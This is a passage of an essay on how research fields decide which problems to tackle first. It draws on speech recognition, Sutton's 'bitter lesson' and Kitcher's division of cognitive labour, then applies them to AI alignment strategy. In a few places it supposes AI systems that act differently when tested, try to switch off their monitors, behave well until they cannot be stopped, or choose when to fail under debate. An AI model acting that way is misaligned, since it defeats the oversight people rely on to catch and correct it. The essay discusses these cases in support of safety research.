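The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce those sounds. The second is the probability that anyone would say those words. "She bought ice cream" and "she bought I scream" sound almost the same, so the choice between them depends on the second factor.

A linguist in the group offered to supply that factor by writing "a little grammar", but never did. The group instead counted how often each word followed the previous two in a large collection of text. Many sensible three-word sequences never occur in such a collection, and a probability of zero would stop the recogniser from ever choosing them. So the group took a weighted average of three frequencies: how often the word follows the previous two, how often it follows the previous one, and how often it occurs overall. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and "cream" never follows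 "bought ice" in the text but follows "ice" 2 percent of the time and makes up 0.1 percent of all words. Its probability is then 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0061, so the recogniser can still choose it.

By 1984 IBM's Tangora system could transcribe sentences from a 5,000-word vocabulary in roughly real time, as long as the speaker paused between words. It had no account of grammar or meaning, so breakthroughs in high-level knowledge turned out not to be necessary first. Huang and colleagues explain that linguists and AI researchers doubted such simple models because language obviously doesn't work that way, but the models only had to approximate it usefully.

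IBM still relied on some human knowledge. It used a pronunciation dictionary, and in 1987 it commissioned people in Lancaster to mark the grammatical structure of many English sentences so that a program could learn from them.

### What shared tests changed

Another claim about what to work on first had held speech research back. Liberman's obituary *Fred Jelinek* describes how John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, argued in the 1960s that engineers were wasting money on speech recognition and machine translation because the underlying science wasn't ready. Most American work in both fields stopped or shrank to very limited problems. Pierce also complained that a typical project was "an experience, not an experiment", because nobody learned anything definite from it.

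Pierce was largely wrong about the order. Decades of engineering produced workable recognisers, and linguists can now use the tools to study speech on a scale that was impossible before. But his complaint about evidence was fair, and Jelinek's group responded to it by comparing methods on the same recordings with an automatic score. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new DARPA programme in which every research group worked this way. The 1970s programme had set common targets but let groups choose different tasks, which is why its results are hard to compare.

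Some researchers said the frequent tests felt like being back in kindergarten. But newcomers could join easily because the data and the task came ready-made. Small improvements also added up, and DARPA could show steady progress to the people who paid for it long before there was much to sell. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* reports that word errors fell by more than a factor of five in about a decade.

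Shared tests thus let researchers compare methods without first agreeing on a theory of language. They work especially well for speech because a person can listen to the recording and write down the right answer, and because a recogniser doesn't behave differently when it is being tested. With the most capable AI systems, people can't always tell what the right answer is, and a system may behave differently when it detects a test.

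### The bitter lesson and a reply

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, uses speech recognition as an example in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), along with chess, Go and computer vision. He claims that AI research has repeatedly followed the same pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first and satisfies them. Later, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even hinders further improvement. A breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach, which uses far more computation for search and learning. Sutton thinks researchers repeat this pattern because they plan as if computing power were fixed, although it becomes much cheaper over slightly more time than a typical project lasts.

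The speech case supports Sutton only in outline. He writes that statistical methods won the DARPA competition of the 1970s, but their success came later. Harpy won the competition by searching more, but people had written its grammar and pronunciation rules, and its builders had left out the transition probabilities that Dragon used.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week with *A Better Lesson*, which argues that human ingenuity had only moved to other parts of AI, such as the design of networks. Engineers designed image-recognition networks so that they didn't have to learn separately that a cat can appear in any part of a picture. The networks did worse where designers left such knowledge out. One mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign, which Brooks says no human would do, because people know that stop signs are red. Collecting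 and labelling more pictures might fix this, but then people would be putting the same knowledge in through the labels. Brooks wanted researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including this work and the electricity.

IBM's annotators in Lancaster are a good example of what Brooks meant. His doubts about whether the field could afford so much computation have held up less well, since companies proved willing to pay. Senator cites corporate investment in AI of more than $252 billion in 2024. Sutton's and Brooks's arguments are more compatible than their titles suggest, because Sutton writes mostly about which methods perform best in the end, and Brooks about what people still have to do to make them work. A commenter on Brooks's post suggested building in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones, but admitted that it's not at all obvious how to do this.

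### Does the lesson carry over to safety?

Some parts of alignment have gone much as Sutton would predict. Language models learned to understand everyday instructions without a formal theory of human values. They also learned to write proofs that used to take experts years. If researchers expect general methods to supply a skill soon, they have a good reason not to spend a decade building it by hand.

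Sutton's lesson is about the long run, though. Speech recognition improved over some forty years, and the wait did little harm because people could type instead. If the strategic claims in the table are right, a method of controlling powerful AI that arrives ten years after the AI would be useless.

Search and learning also need a score to improve against. A chess program can be scored on whether it wins, and a speech recogniser on how closely its output matches a transcript. In alignment, finding a score that stays reliable is part of the problem. More computing power would not have made the user ratings behind ChatGPT's flattery a better measure.

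How good a solution has to be depends on the consequences of failure. Harpy's 5 percent error rate was fine for finding documents. Suppose a monitor misses 5 percent of an AI system's attempts to switch the monitor off, and each miss is independent. The monitor has a 95 percent chance of catching the first attempt, but over 14 attempts the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 percent. If people respond to the first alarm and can recover from a single miss, a partial solution may be quite good. It isn't if one miss is irreversible or the system learns which attempts go unnoticed. We can't learn from the history of speech recognition which of these situations applies.

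### Few cases, chosen for their fame

The eight cases are a small sample, and they aren't independent. Feigenbaum, Lenat and McCarthy all worked at Stanford, and the consortium that first paid for Cyc was a response to the Fifth Generation. The alignment programmes also share people and arguments.

The cases are also famous, mostly because something went wrong or people argued about them. Successful foundations attract less attention. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes how early AI researchers created the language Lisp because existing programming methods were too awkward for logical formulas and proofs. Lisp needed automatic memory management, which later spread to mainstream languages such as Java. The researchers built a basic tool before the applications, and that work proved useful well beyond AI.

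Hindsight makes the winners look more obvious than they were. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, the language researcher Bob Moore recalls hearing Jelinek speak in 1984 and feeling sure that his approach "could not possibly be useful". Participants' memories can also mislead. Jelinek, who championed statistical methods, remembered Dragon as clearly the best recogniser in the DARPA programme, but by Reddy's figures from the time, Dragon got about half its sentences wrong, and Harpy was the system that met the targets.

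Abandoned approaches also sometimes become useful again. Logic lost its place as the main way to build intelligent machines, but in 2026 the proof checker Lean verified proofs that AI systems had found. The logicists hadn't planned for this, and it doesn't vindicate their claim about what had to come first. But it shows that being overtaken is a poor measure of whether a line of research was worth pursuing.

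Neural networks, too, once looked like a failure. The perceptron, an early version, adds up a number for each active input and switches on if the total passes a threshold. It can't control a hall light that should be on when exactly one of two switches is up. A total of zero must not pass the threshold, and each switch's number must pass it alone, so the two numbers together also pass it and the light stays on when both switches are up. According to Senator, researchers largely abandoned perceptrons after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that they couldn't compute this and some other functions. Adding a layer between input and output solves the problem, but the breakthrough in computer vision came only in 2012. A funder who dropped every approach after twenty disappointing years would have dropped neural networks. The alignment programmes in the table are much younger than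 neural networks were when they succeeded.

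## Ordering alignment problems when methods may change

Alignment researchers have to choose their problems now, although the systems that matter most may rely on methods nobody uses yet. In 2018, just after attending a workshop on AI safety, the researcher Jon Gauthier used the term *paradigmatic gap* for the danger that today's solutions may depend so heavily on today's methods that they won't work on the systems that need them.

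Gauthier's example was horse manure. In the 1890s New York had more than 100,000 horses pulling cabs, buses and freight. Their manure blew about as dust in dry weather, ran through the streets in wet weather, and attracted flies that spread typhoid. A planner could have restricted horses, which would have stalled the city's growth, or improved waste removal. Gauthier admits he would have worked on waste removal. Then electric trams and motor vehicles replaced the horses, and the problem went away.

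A solution can become useless even if the problem remains. Runaway horses injured pedestrians, as cars do now, but the precautions people took against horses look nothing like airbags or traffic lights.

Gauthier expected most of the basic features of machine learning in 2018 to be obsolete within decades, including training by small adjustments to a system's parameters and training a system first and deploying it afterwards. Eight years later, developers still build the leading models in both ways. But he also said that specifying rewards might be a problem specific to the methods of the time, and language models have since made a large part of it easier.

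The horse example leaves out the people who lived in New York before the cars came. Street cleaning protected them from typhoid even though cars would later make it obsolete. Similarly, research that works only on today's AI systems can prevent harm from them.

### Christiano's bet on familiar methods

Two years before Gauthier wrote, Paul Christiano argued that alignment researchers should bet mainly on existing methods. He asked them to imagine "prosaic" AGI, which can do what people do but is built without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. *Prosaic alignment* is research that assumes powerful AI will come from methods much like today's.

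Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10 percent. He considered that enough to justify working on its alignment, because nobody knew how to align even this kind of system and he didn't expect people to learn how just by building one. He also thought prosaic AGI was more likely if powerful AI arrived soon, in which case an hour of alignment research might be worth ten times as much as if it arrived later. If prosaic alignment turned out to be impossible, people needed to know early, so that governments and companies could agree not to build such systems.

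He also answered people who wanted to wait until they knew more. Suppose the first powerful AI could have one of four equally likely designs, each needing a completely different solution. A team that picks one today has a one-in-four chance of being right, so waiting would make its work at most four times as valuable. In general, the gain from knowing the design is at most 1 divided by the probability of the likeliest one. That limit is small if one design is fairly likely, but with a hundred equally likely designs, waiting could make the work a hundred times as valuable.

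So far Christiano's bet looks good. Many of the researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) expected the first human-level AI to be a larger language model with some additions, while a few thought it would take bigger breakthroughs. *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of the field by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, accepts that the prosaic prediction has proved correct.

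*What just happened?* is much more critical of the research strategy. Christiano contrasted prosaic alignment with the view that people must first understand intelligence more deeply. The paper points out a third possibility, in which engineers build neural networks without that understanding and somebody then uses a theory of intelligence to align them. In that case, Christiano was right about how people would build AI, but his being right doesn't show that theory is unnecessary.

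The history also criticizes alignment research for helping to speed up AI. Christiano and others at OpenAI worked on training language models with human ratings of their answers. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model over a hundred times larger that had learned only from examples. OpenAI then used human ratings to train ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into AI. Christiano doubts that this kind of training mattered much to ChatGPT's success. Even so, research that fits today's methods well is also likely to improve them, so it can bring a deadline closer while helping people prepare for it.

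One LessWrong commenter imagined applying the prosaic strategy in 2010, with a tiny organisation trying to align scaled-up versions of that year's best AI. Most of its technical results would probably have led nowhere. But early successes might have attracted people and money, which the group could have redirected once deep learning began to outperform other methods. The group might equally have become a laughing stock by 2015, or found it too hard to change direction.

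Another commenter suggested that the group could have made datasets and public rankings, which stay useful for longer. For example, researchers could have used a large collection of human judgements about acceptable behaviour to train or test whatever came next. Shared recordings similarly let speech researchers compare successive methods.

### Thinking ahead of the technology

Bensinger, a longtime MIRI staff member, thinks AI researchers should have started much earlier, and on different questions. He tried to describe what researchers do in most of the worlds that survive powerful AI. They work out what makes an approach possible to align before committing to it, and avoid enormous neural networks that nobody understands. They predict features of future systems, test their predictions, and work backwards to something useful today. They don't try to align ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot,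 just because it is the latest thing. They treat expert systems as toys for sharpening their intuitions, never as a direct path to AGI.

One commenter replied that this argument reverses a conditional probability. Most concert pianists started as small children, but that doesn't tell a promising sixteen-year-old beginner how likely she is to succeed. Likewise, even if most surviving worlds think far ahead, people in a world that failed to do so still need to know their own chances and what would improve them. The commenter also suspected that Bensinger's reasoning would have led people to predict nuclear annihilation.

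The history of symbolic AI is also a problem for Bensinger's view. Lenat and Hayes reasoned ahead of the technology, at length and with great confidence, and machines turned out not to need what they had prioritized. Bensinger would probably answer, fairly, that they didn't test their predictions enough. But it is hard to test predictions about a kind of system that doesn't exist, so his advice is least practical before the system is built, which is when he most wants people to follow it.

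In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares describes the difficulty as "a challenge of ordering". He expects that anyone who figures out how a neural network works will find ways to make it more capable before they find out how to direct it, so alignment would always be catching up. He also thinks that some part of the theory must work on the first attempt that matters. For example, a town can make Bob its mock dictator to see how he behaves, but because Bob knows the townspeople can still remove him, the test tells them little about what he would do with an army. Soares no longer thinks it feasible to finish alignment before capabilities arrive, and would rather the world stop and find another route.

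A commenter replied that the Wright brothers spent years making better gliders, found that much of the published aerodynamics was wrong, and collected their own measurements. By this account, they solved steering quickly once they had a glider good enough to steer. The commenter was disputing a popular version of the story, in which rivals fitted engines and crashed while the Wrights solved steering first. If the commenter is right, researchers who insisted on solving control before anyone improved the aircraft would have had nothing to practise on.

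The two sides disagree mostly about whether AI developers will get to practise. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports the optimistic view that AI has advanced in smaller steps than some people feared, so researchers can adjust their safeguards from one model to the next. Such practice helps with failures like ChatGPT's flattery, which people could see and correct. It helps less if a system behaves well until it can no longer be stopped, and nobody knows how common that will be.

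### Ord's five timing effects

Researchers can also ask which work to do early and which to leave for later. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord described five effects that make the value of an hour's work depend on its timing.

*Nearsightedness* is a reason to wait. The further away a danger is, the less people know about its form, so they may work on the wrong problem or on one that somebody else will solve anyway. The other four are reasons to start early:

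- *Course setting:* Someone who finds out that a field is heading in the wrong direction saves more effort by finding out sooner.
- *Self-improvement:* A student who learns statistics at 20 can use it for longer than one who learns it at 50.
- *Growth:* An hour spent recruiting people may produce a hundred hours of work later.
- *Serial depth:* Builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many people they hire.

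Ord concluded that people worried about AI should spend the next decade mainly on the first three and leave most research on specific risks until later. He thought it quite plausible that research on specific risks would be less than a tenth as valuable in 2014 as it would be later. He made exceptions for early research that helps set the course or makes the subject credible enough to attract academics. He was least certain about serial depth, since the business examples he knew involved delays of only a couple of years.

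Ord's advice depended on having plenty of time. He cited a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the leading researchers gave 2050. By 2023, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was about nine years. If they are right, the time for specific research has already come, and any project with a long chain of steps needs to be well under way. When somebody reposted Ord's essay twelve years after it appeared and asked whether the field should have put more into money, influence and community, commenters disagreed about how much of the decade the field had used well.

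### Two examples with made-up numbers

Simple arithmetic can help here, as long as nobody takes the figures seriously. All the numbers in this part are invented for illustration.

Suppose a researcher can choose between two projects. The first depends on today's method of building AI, and is worth 10 if that method lasts and 1 if it doesn't. The second is more general and is worth 4 either way. If p is the probability that the method lasts, the first project has an expected value of 10p + (1 − p), which equals 4 when p is one third. The researcher should choose the first project if they think the method has a better than one-in-three chance of lasting.

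Switching projects is harder for some researchers than for others. A LessWrong commenter on prosaic research suggested that a theorist who retrains might be only 60 percent as productive for a long time. For that person, the method-bound project is worth 6 or 0.6, and it beats the general one only if p is above about 63 percent. So two people with the same views about the future of AI but different skills can reasonably work on different projects.

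For a second example, suppose somebody claims that problem A must come before problem B, and a team has to decide whether to believe it.

| | A really must come first | A needn't come first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Work on A first | 6 | 2 |
| Work on B directly | 1 | 8 |

At even odds, working on A first is worth 4 on average and working directly on B is worth 4.5. The team should go straight to B, though the advantage is small.

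Now suppose the team had a test that showed for certain whether A must come first. The team would then get 6 in one case and 8 in the other, an average of 7. If running the test takes 1 off that average, 6 is left, compared with 4.5 without the test. The test is worth running if it takes off less than 2.5. With a test that is right only 80 percent of the time, the team would average 5.9 by following the result, so that test is worth running if it takes off less than 1.4.

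Cyc's builders and ICOT could both have run such tests with a small part of their budgets, but they mostly measured internal progress and named few results that would have led them to change their plans.

The examples leave out deadlines. If a perfect test takes three years and the team has four, the team may learn the right order too late to benefit. The examples also assume that more people could speed up any work. A chain of three results, each taking two years and depending on the one before, takes six years, so a team that starts five years before a deadline will miss it even with unlimited money.

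Irreversible harm makes the biggest difference. Suppose working on B directly when A should have come first leads to a disaster worth −100 instead of a modest result worth 1. Working on A first is then better if the chance that A must come first exceeds about 5 percent. Strategic ordering claims get much of their force from this risk, which is also why a very promising approach to B doesn't refute them.

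However, the same arithmetic can put almost any problem first, because anyone can argue that there is at least a small chance that solving their favourite problem is necessary to avoid a large enough disaster. When several people argue this way for different problems, the size of the disaster no longer helps to choose between them, and they have to argue about the evidence again. Waiting for A also avoids the disaster only if every other team waits too, and MIRI, for example, could put off building powerful AI itself but couldn't make OpenAI do the same.

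### Why a field should split up

If every researcher made the same calculation with the same numbers, they would all choose the same project. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) explains why that can be bad for a field even if nobody has made a mistake. In his example, chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule can either study X-ray photographs or make guesses with toy models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give each chemist the better chance, so everyone uses X-rays, and they still haven't found the structure.

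In one version of Kitcher's model, the chance that a method succeeds when n people use it is p × (1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the method's maximum chance of success, and k is how quickly the chance approaches p as people are added. Each extra person adds less than the one before. An illustrative case has 100 chemists, a k of 0.05, and a p of 0.6 for using X-rays and 0.3 for building models. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the methods can't both work.

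| Chemists using X-rays | Chemists using models | Chance that somebody succeeds |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0 | 60% |
| 72 | 28 | 81% |
| 57 | 43 | 83% |

The best split sends 43 chemists to the method they all consider worse. If each chemist cared only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method had an equal chance of getting it, they would end up in the 72–28 split. Some would leave the crowded method because they would compete with fewer rivals for the prize if the other method worked. Chemists who care only about the prize would therefore do almost as well as they would under perfect planning.

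With fewer than about 14 chemists, the best plan in this example is to put them all on X-rays. Small fields have a better excuse for concentrating on one approach. This partly excuses how few approaches alignment researchers had tried when only a couple of dozen people worked on the subject, though the excuse gets weaker as the field grows.

Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. Nobody gains by switching to such a method alone, so a large community can get stuck on the popular one. He suggests that laboratory directors can help because their staff move with them. A funder who pays for ten people at once could have the same effect. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, replies that moving scientists between methods is hard in practice and puts more weight on whom a field trains and recruits. In AI, this suggests sending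 newcomers to neglected problems rather than asking experienced people to retrain.

Kitcher's real example of a useful minority is Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move the continents. The researchers who kept working on neural networks played much the same role in AI.

The model assumes that everyone recognises a correct answer when somebody finds it, which may not be true in alignment. Chemists can check a proposed structure, but Soares worries that regulators, and perhaps researchers, will face many confident proposals for aligning AI and have no reliable way to tell which ones work. Splitting up would then produce more proposals but not necessarily a solution, so any sensible portfolio should include work on better ways of checking.

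### Which problems depend on current methods?

Some alignment problems depend on today's methods much more than others, and it helps to sort them by this before deciding how many people should work on each. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Research | What it needs to be true of the AI system | If methods change |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a model's written reasoning | It reasons in words that people can follow | Stops working |
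| Steering a network by changing its activity | Developers can find meaningful patterns inside it | Needs redoing |
| Explaining why particular training settings work | It learns by small adjustments to its weights | Mostly lost |
| Writing values in prose | It understands ordinary language | Survives in any system that reads well |
| Supervising work that people can't judge | It can help a weaker judge | The problem survives, but some guarantees may not |
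| Limiting access and requiring approval | It can't get around the limits | Mostly survives |
| Proving that software won't crash | Nothing | Survives |

*Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes both questions tied to current training methods and broader ones. One question is why certain batch sizes (the number of examples a network processes before each adjustment) work better than others. The answer will matter only as long as people train networks this way. A broader question, which applies to anything that learns from data, is how a system will behave outside its training examples, given that infinitely many rules fit those examples equally well.

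Monitoring models through their written reasoning is an especially fragile method, because it could stop being useful without any change of paradigm, and some of the newest models are already harder to monitor this way. The chance that a method may not last is often a reason to use it sooner. While models still reason in readable words, researchers can collect cases in which the words reveal a plan and check whether tools that examine the network's internal activity detect the same plan. Those cases would remain useful for testing other tools even if written reasoning becomes unreliable.

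Nayebi (2025) complains that current alignment approaches concentrate on particular families of models, or even particular features inside them, and offer hardly any guarantees. He looks instead for barriers that would limit any method, even under ideal conditions. Such a barrier would show researchers what not to attempt, whatever AI looks like in twenty years, but it wouldn't show a company what to do about the model it is releasing next month. General results also raise the worry Dewey had about MIRI's theory, that a result can apply to every system in principle but help with none in practice.

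### Keeping the assumptions attached

Even mathematical results can lose their value when an assumption fails. For years, many computer scientists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Each puzzle is a list of requirements, and each requirement is met if at least one of its three conditions holds, such as "the lamp is on, or the door is shut, or the fan is off". The solver has to find settings that meet every requirement or show that none exist. Under the hypothesis, the worst-case solving time must grow exponentially with the number of things to set.

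In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, a method that solves the puzzle in less than exponential time. A great many theorems have the form "if the hypothesis is true, then this other problem is hard too". Those theorems are still correct, but because the hypothesis they assume is false, they no longer support the conclusion that the other problem is hard. Somebody who had recorded only "this problem is hard" would have to go back and find out why they believed it. (The more famous question of whether P equals NP remains open.)

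Alignment researchers want theorems of a similar kind. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* calls for formal guarantees about methods in which people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, and for the conditions under which these methods work. One such method is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Researchers hope that honesty is the winning strategy. A proof of this may describe what happens once neither debater can do better by changing strategy, in which case it applies to a real system only if training has come close enough to that point.

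A careful statement of the result would therefore include the condition about training, along with any unproved hypothesis from mathematics. If either fails, people can see immediately which conclusions to reconsider. Cyc's contexts did something like this for its assertions. Alignment researchers could also record the conditions of their experiments, for example that a monitor caught 95 percent of bad actions in models that reasoned in readable English.

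### When AI does the research

Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries show how quickly the effort needed for some research can fall. If an AI system will soon be able to do a task in a week, a person who spends two years on it now has probably wasted most of that time, unless other work needs the result sooner. ARIA followed this reasoning when it cancelled its £18 million competition.

Such savings depend on checking the work quickly, as a proof checker does. No equivalent checker exists for an explanation of why a neural network behaves as it does, or for an argument that a safety plan covers every serious risk. An AI system could write a hundred plausible plans in an afternoon, and people would need much longer to work out which, if any, were sound. If the AI has learned to write what its readers find convincing, more plans could even make things worse.

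It therefore makes sense to leave long proofs and well-defined programming tasks until AI can do them, and to spend human time on deciding what to prove, writing down exactly what a safe system would do, and finding ways to check open-ended work. The tests in the second worked example also become more worthwhile. If AI reduces the resources needed for a perfect test from 3 units to 1, a team that was right to skip the test should now run it.

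Soares is much less hopeful about getting help from AI. He expects AI systems to be useful for capabilities research long before they are useful for alignment, and doubts that they would want to help by the time they could. The first claim is plausible because researchers can measure capabilities with tests, but nobody has a trustworthy measure of alignment. If he is right, AI research assistants will shorten the time left for alignment research faster than they reduce the work. They may also find new ways to build AI, which could make today's methods out of date sooner than the people working on them expect.

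For the same reason, the problem of supervising work that people can't judge should rank high on the list. Researchers will need some solution to it before they can rely on AI for the rest of alignment. This is also a claim about ordering, and it could turn out like the others. But people can test it early by giving AI systems research tasks with known answers and seeing whether a supervisor who doesn't know the answers can tell good work from bad.

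### How recent agendas choose

Two international efforts have recently had to turn considerations like these into lists. Neither is organised around a single problem that must come first.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund that awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Its backers include governments, charities, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. The fund aims to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and to design systems that don't try. Someone who expected alignment research to fail could therefore still find the first goal worth working on.

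UK AISI deliberately looked for research areas that it thought the field underrates. This is close to what Kitcher's model recommends, because an extra person usually adds most where few people are working. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* groups the subjects by academic discipline, from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so that a mathematician or a psychologist can find a suitable question without first joining the field. The institute warns that some areas have longer descriptions only because it and its collaborators know them better. It also welcomes projects that aren't on the list.

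UK AISI's own alignment team has a narrower plan, which does have an order. Its research agenda starts with a known flaw in debate, the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can build an argument so complicated that finding its mistake is harder than building the argument was, so the honest debater may lose. If researchers fix that, they should usually be able to use existing theory to show that debate works in all but a small fraction of cases. But the theory treats those failures as random, and a sufficiently advanced system might choose when to fail. The team would then need a way to limit what the system can do in those cases.

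These steps form the kind of chain that Ord saw as a reason to start some research early. They are also specific enough for outsiders to see whether the first has succeeded. A portfolio can reasonably include several such plans, as long as the whole field doesn't depend on any of them.

Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses a different principle, seeking research areas "broadly agreed to be valuable". Singapore AISI's new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It covers assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them, and also sorts its priorities by policy area. It places more emphasis than the 2025 edition on AI agents and on how well society can withstand harm from AI. The part on development goes from specifying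 a system's purpose to building the system and then verifying it, a common order in engineering.

Broad agreement is useful when governments need to cooperate. It also protects against one person's eccentric mistakes, but less so against mistakes that most of the field shares. AI researchers at a similar meeting in 1985 might well have agreed that knowledge acquisition was important and left out neural networks. AISI's search for underrated areas is more likely to find such an approach, though it will also find more that deserve to be neglected. It is better to have both kinds of list than either alone.

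A portfolio also needs funding that lasts as long as its slowest projects. In February 2026 the British government announced, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, that the Alignment Project would open a second round. The institute now considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers with a two-year experiment can probably plan around that, but it is harder for those whose work has several stages, each dependent on the result of the last.
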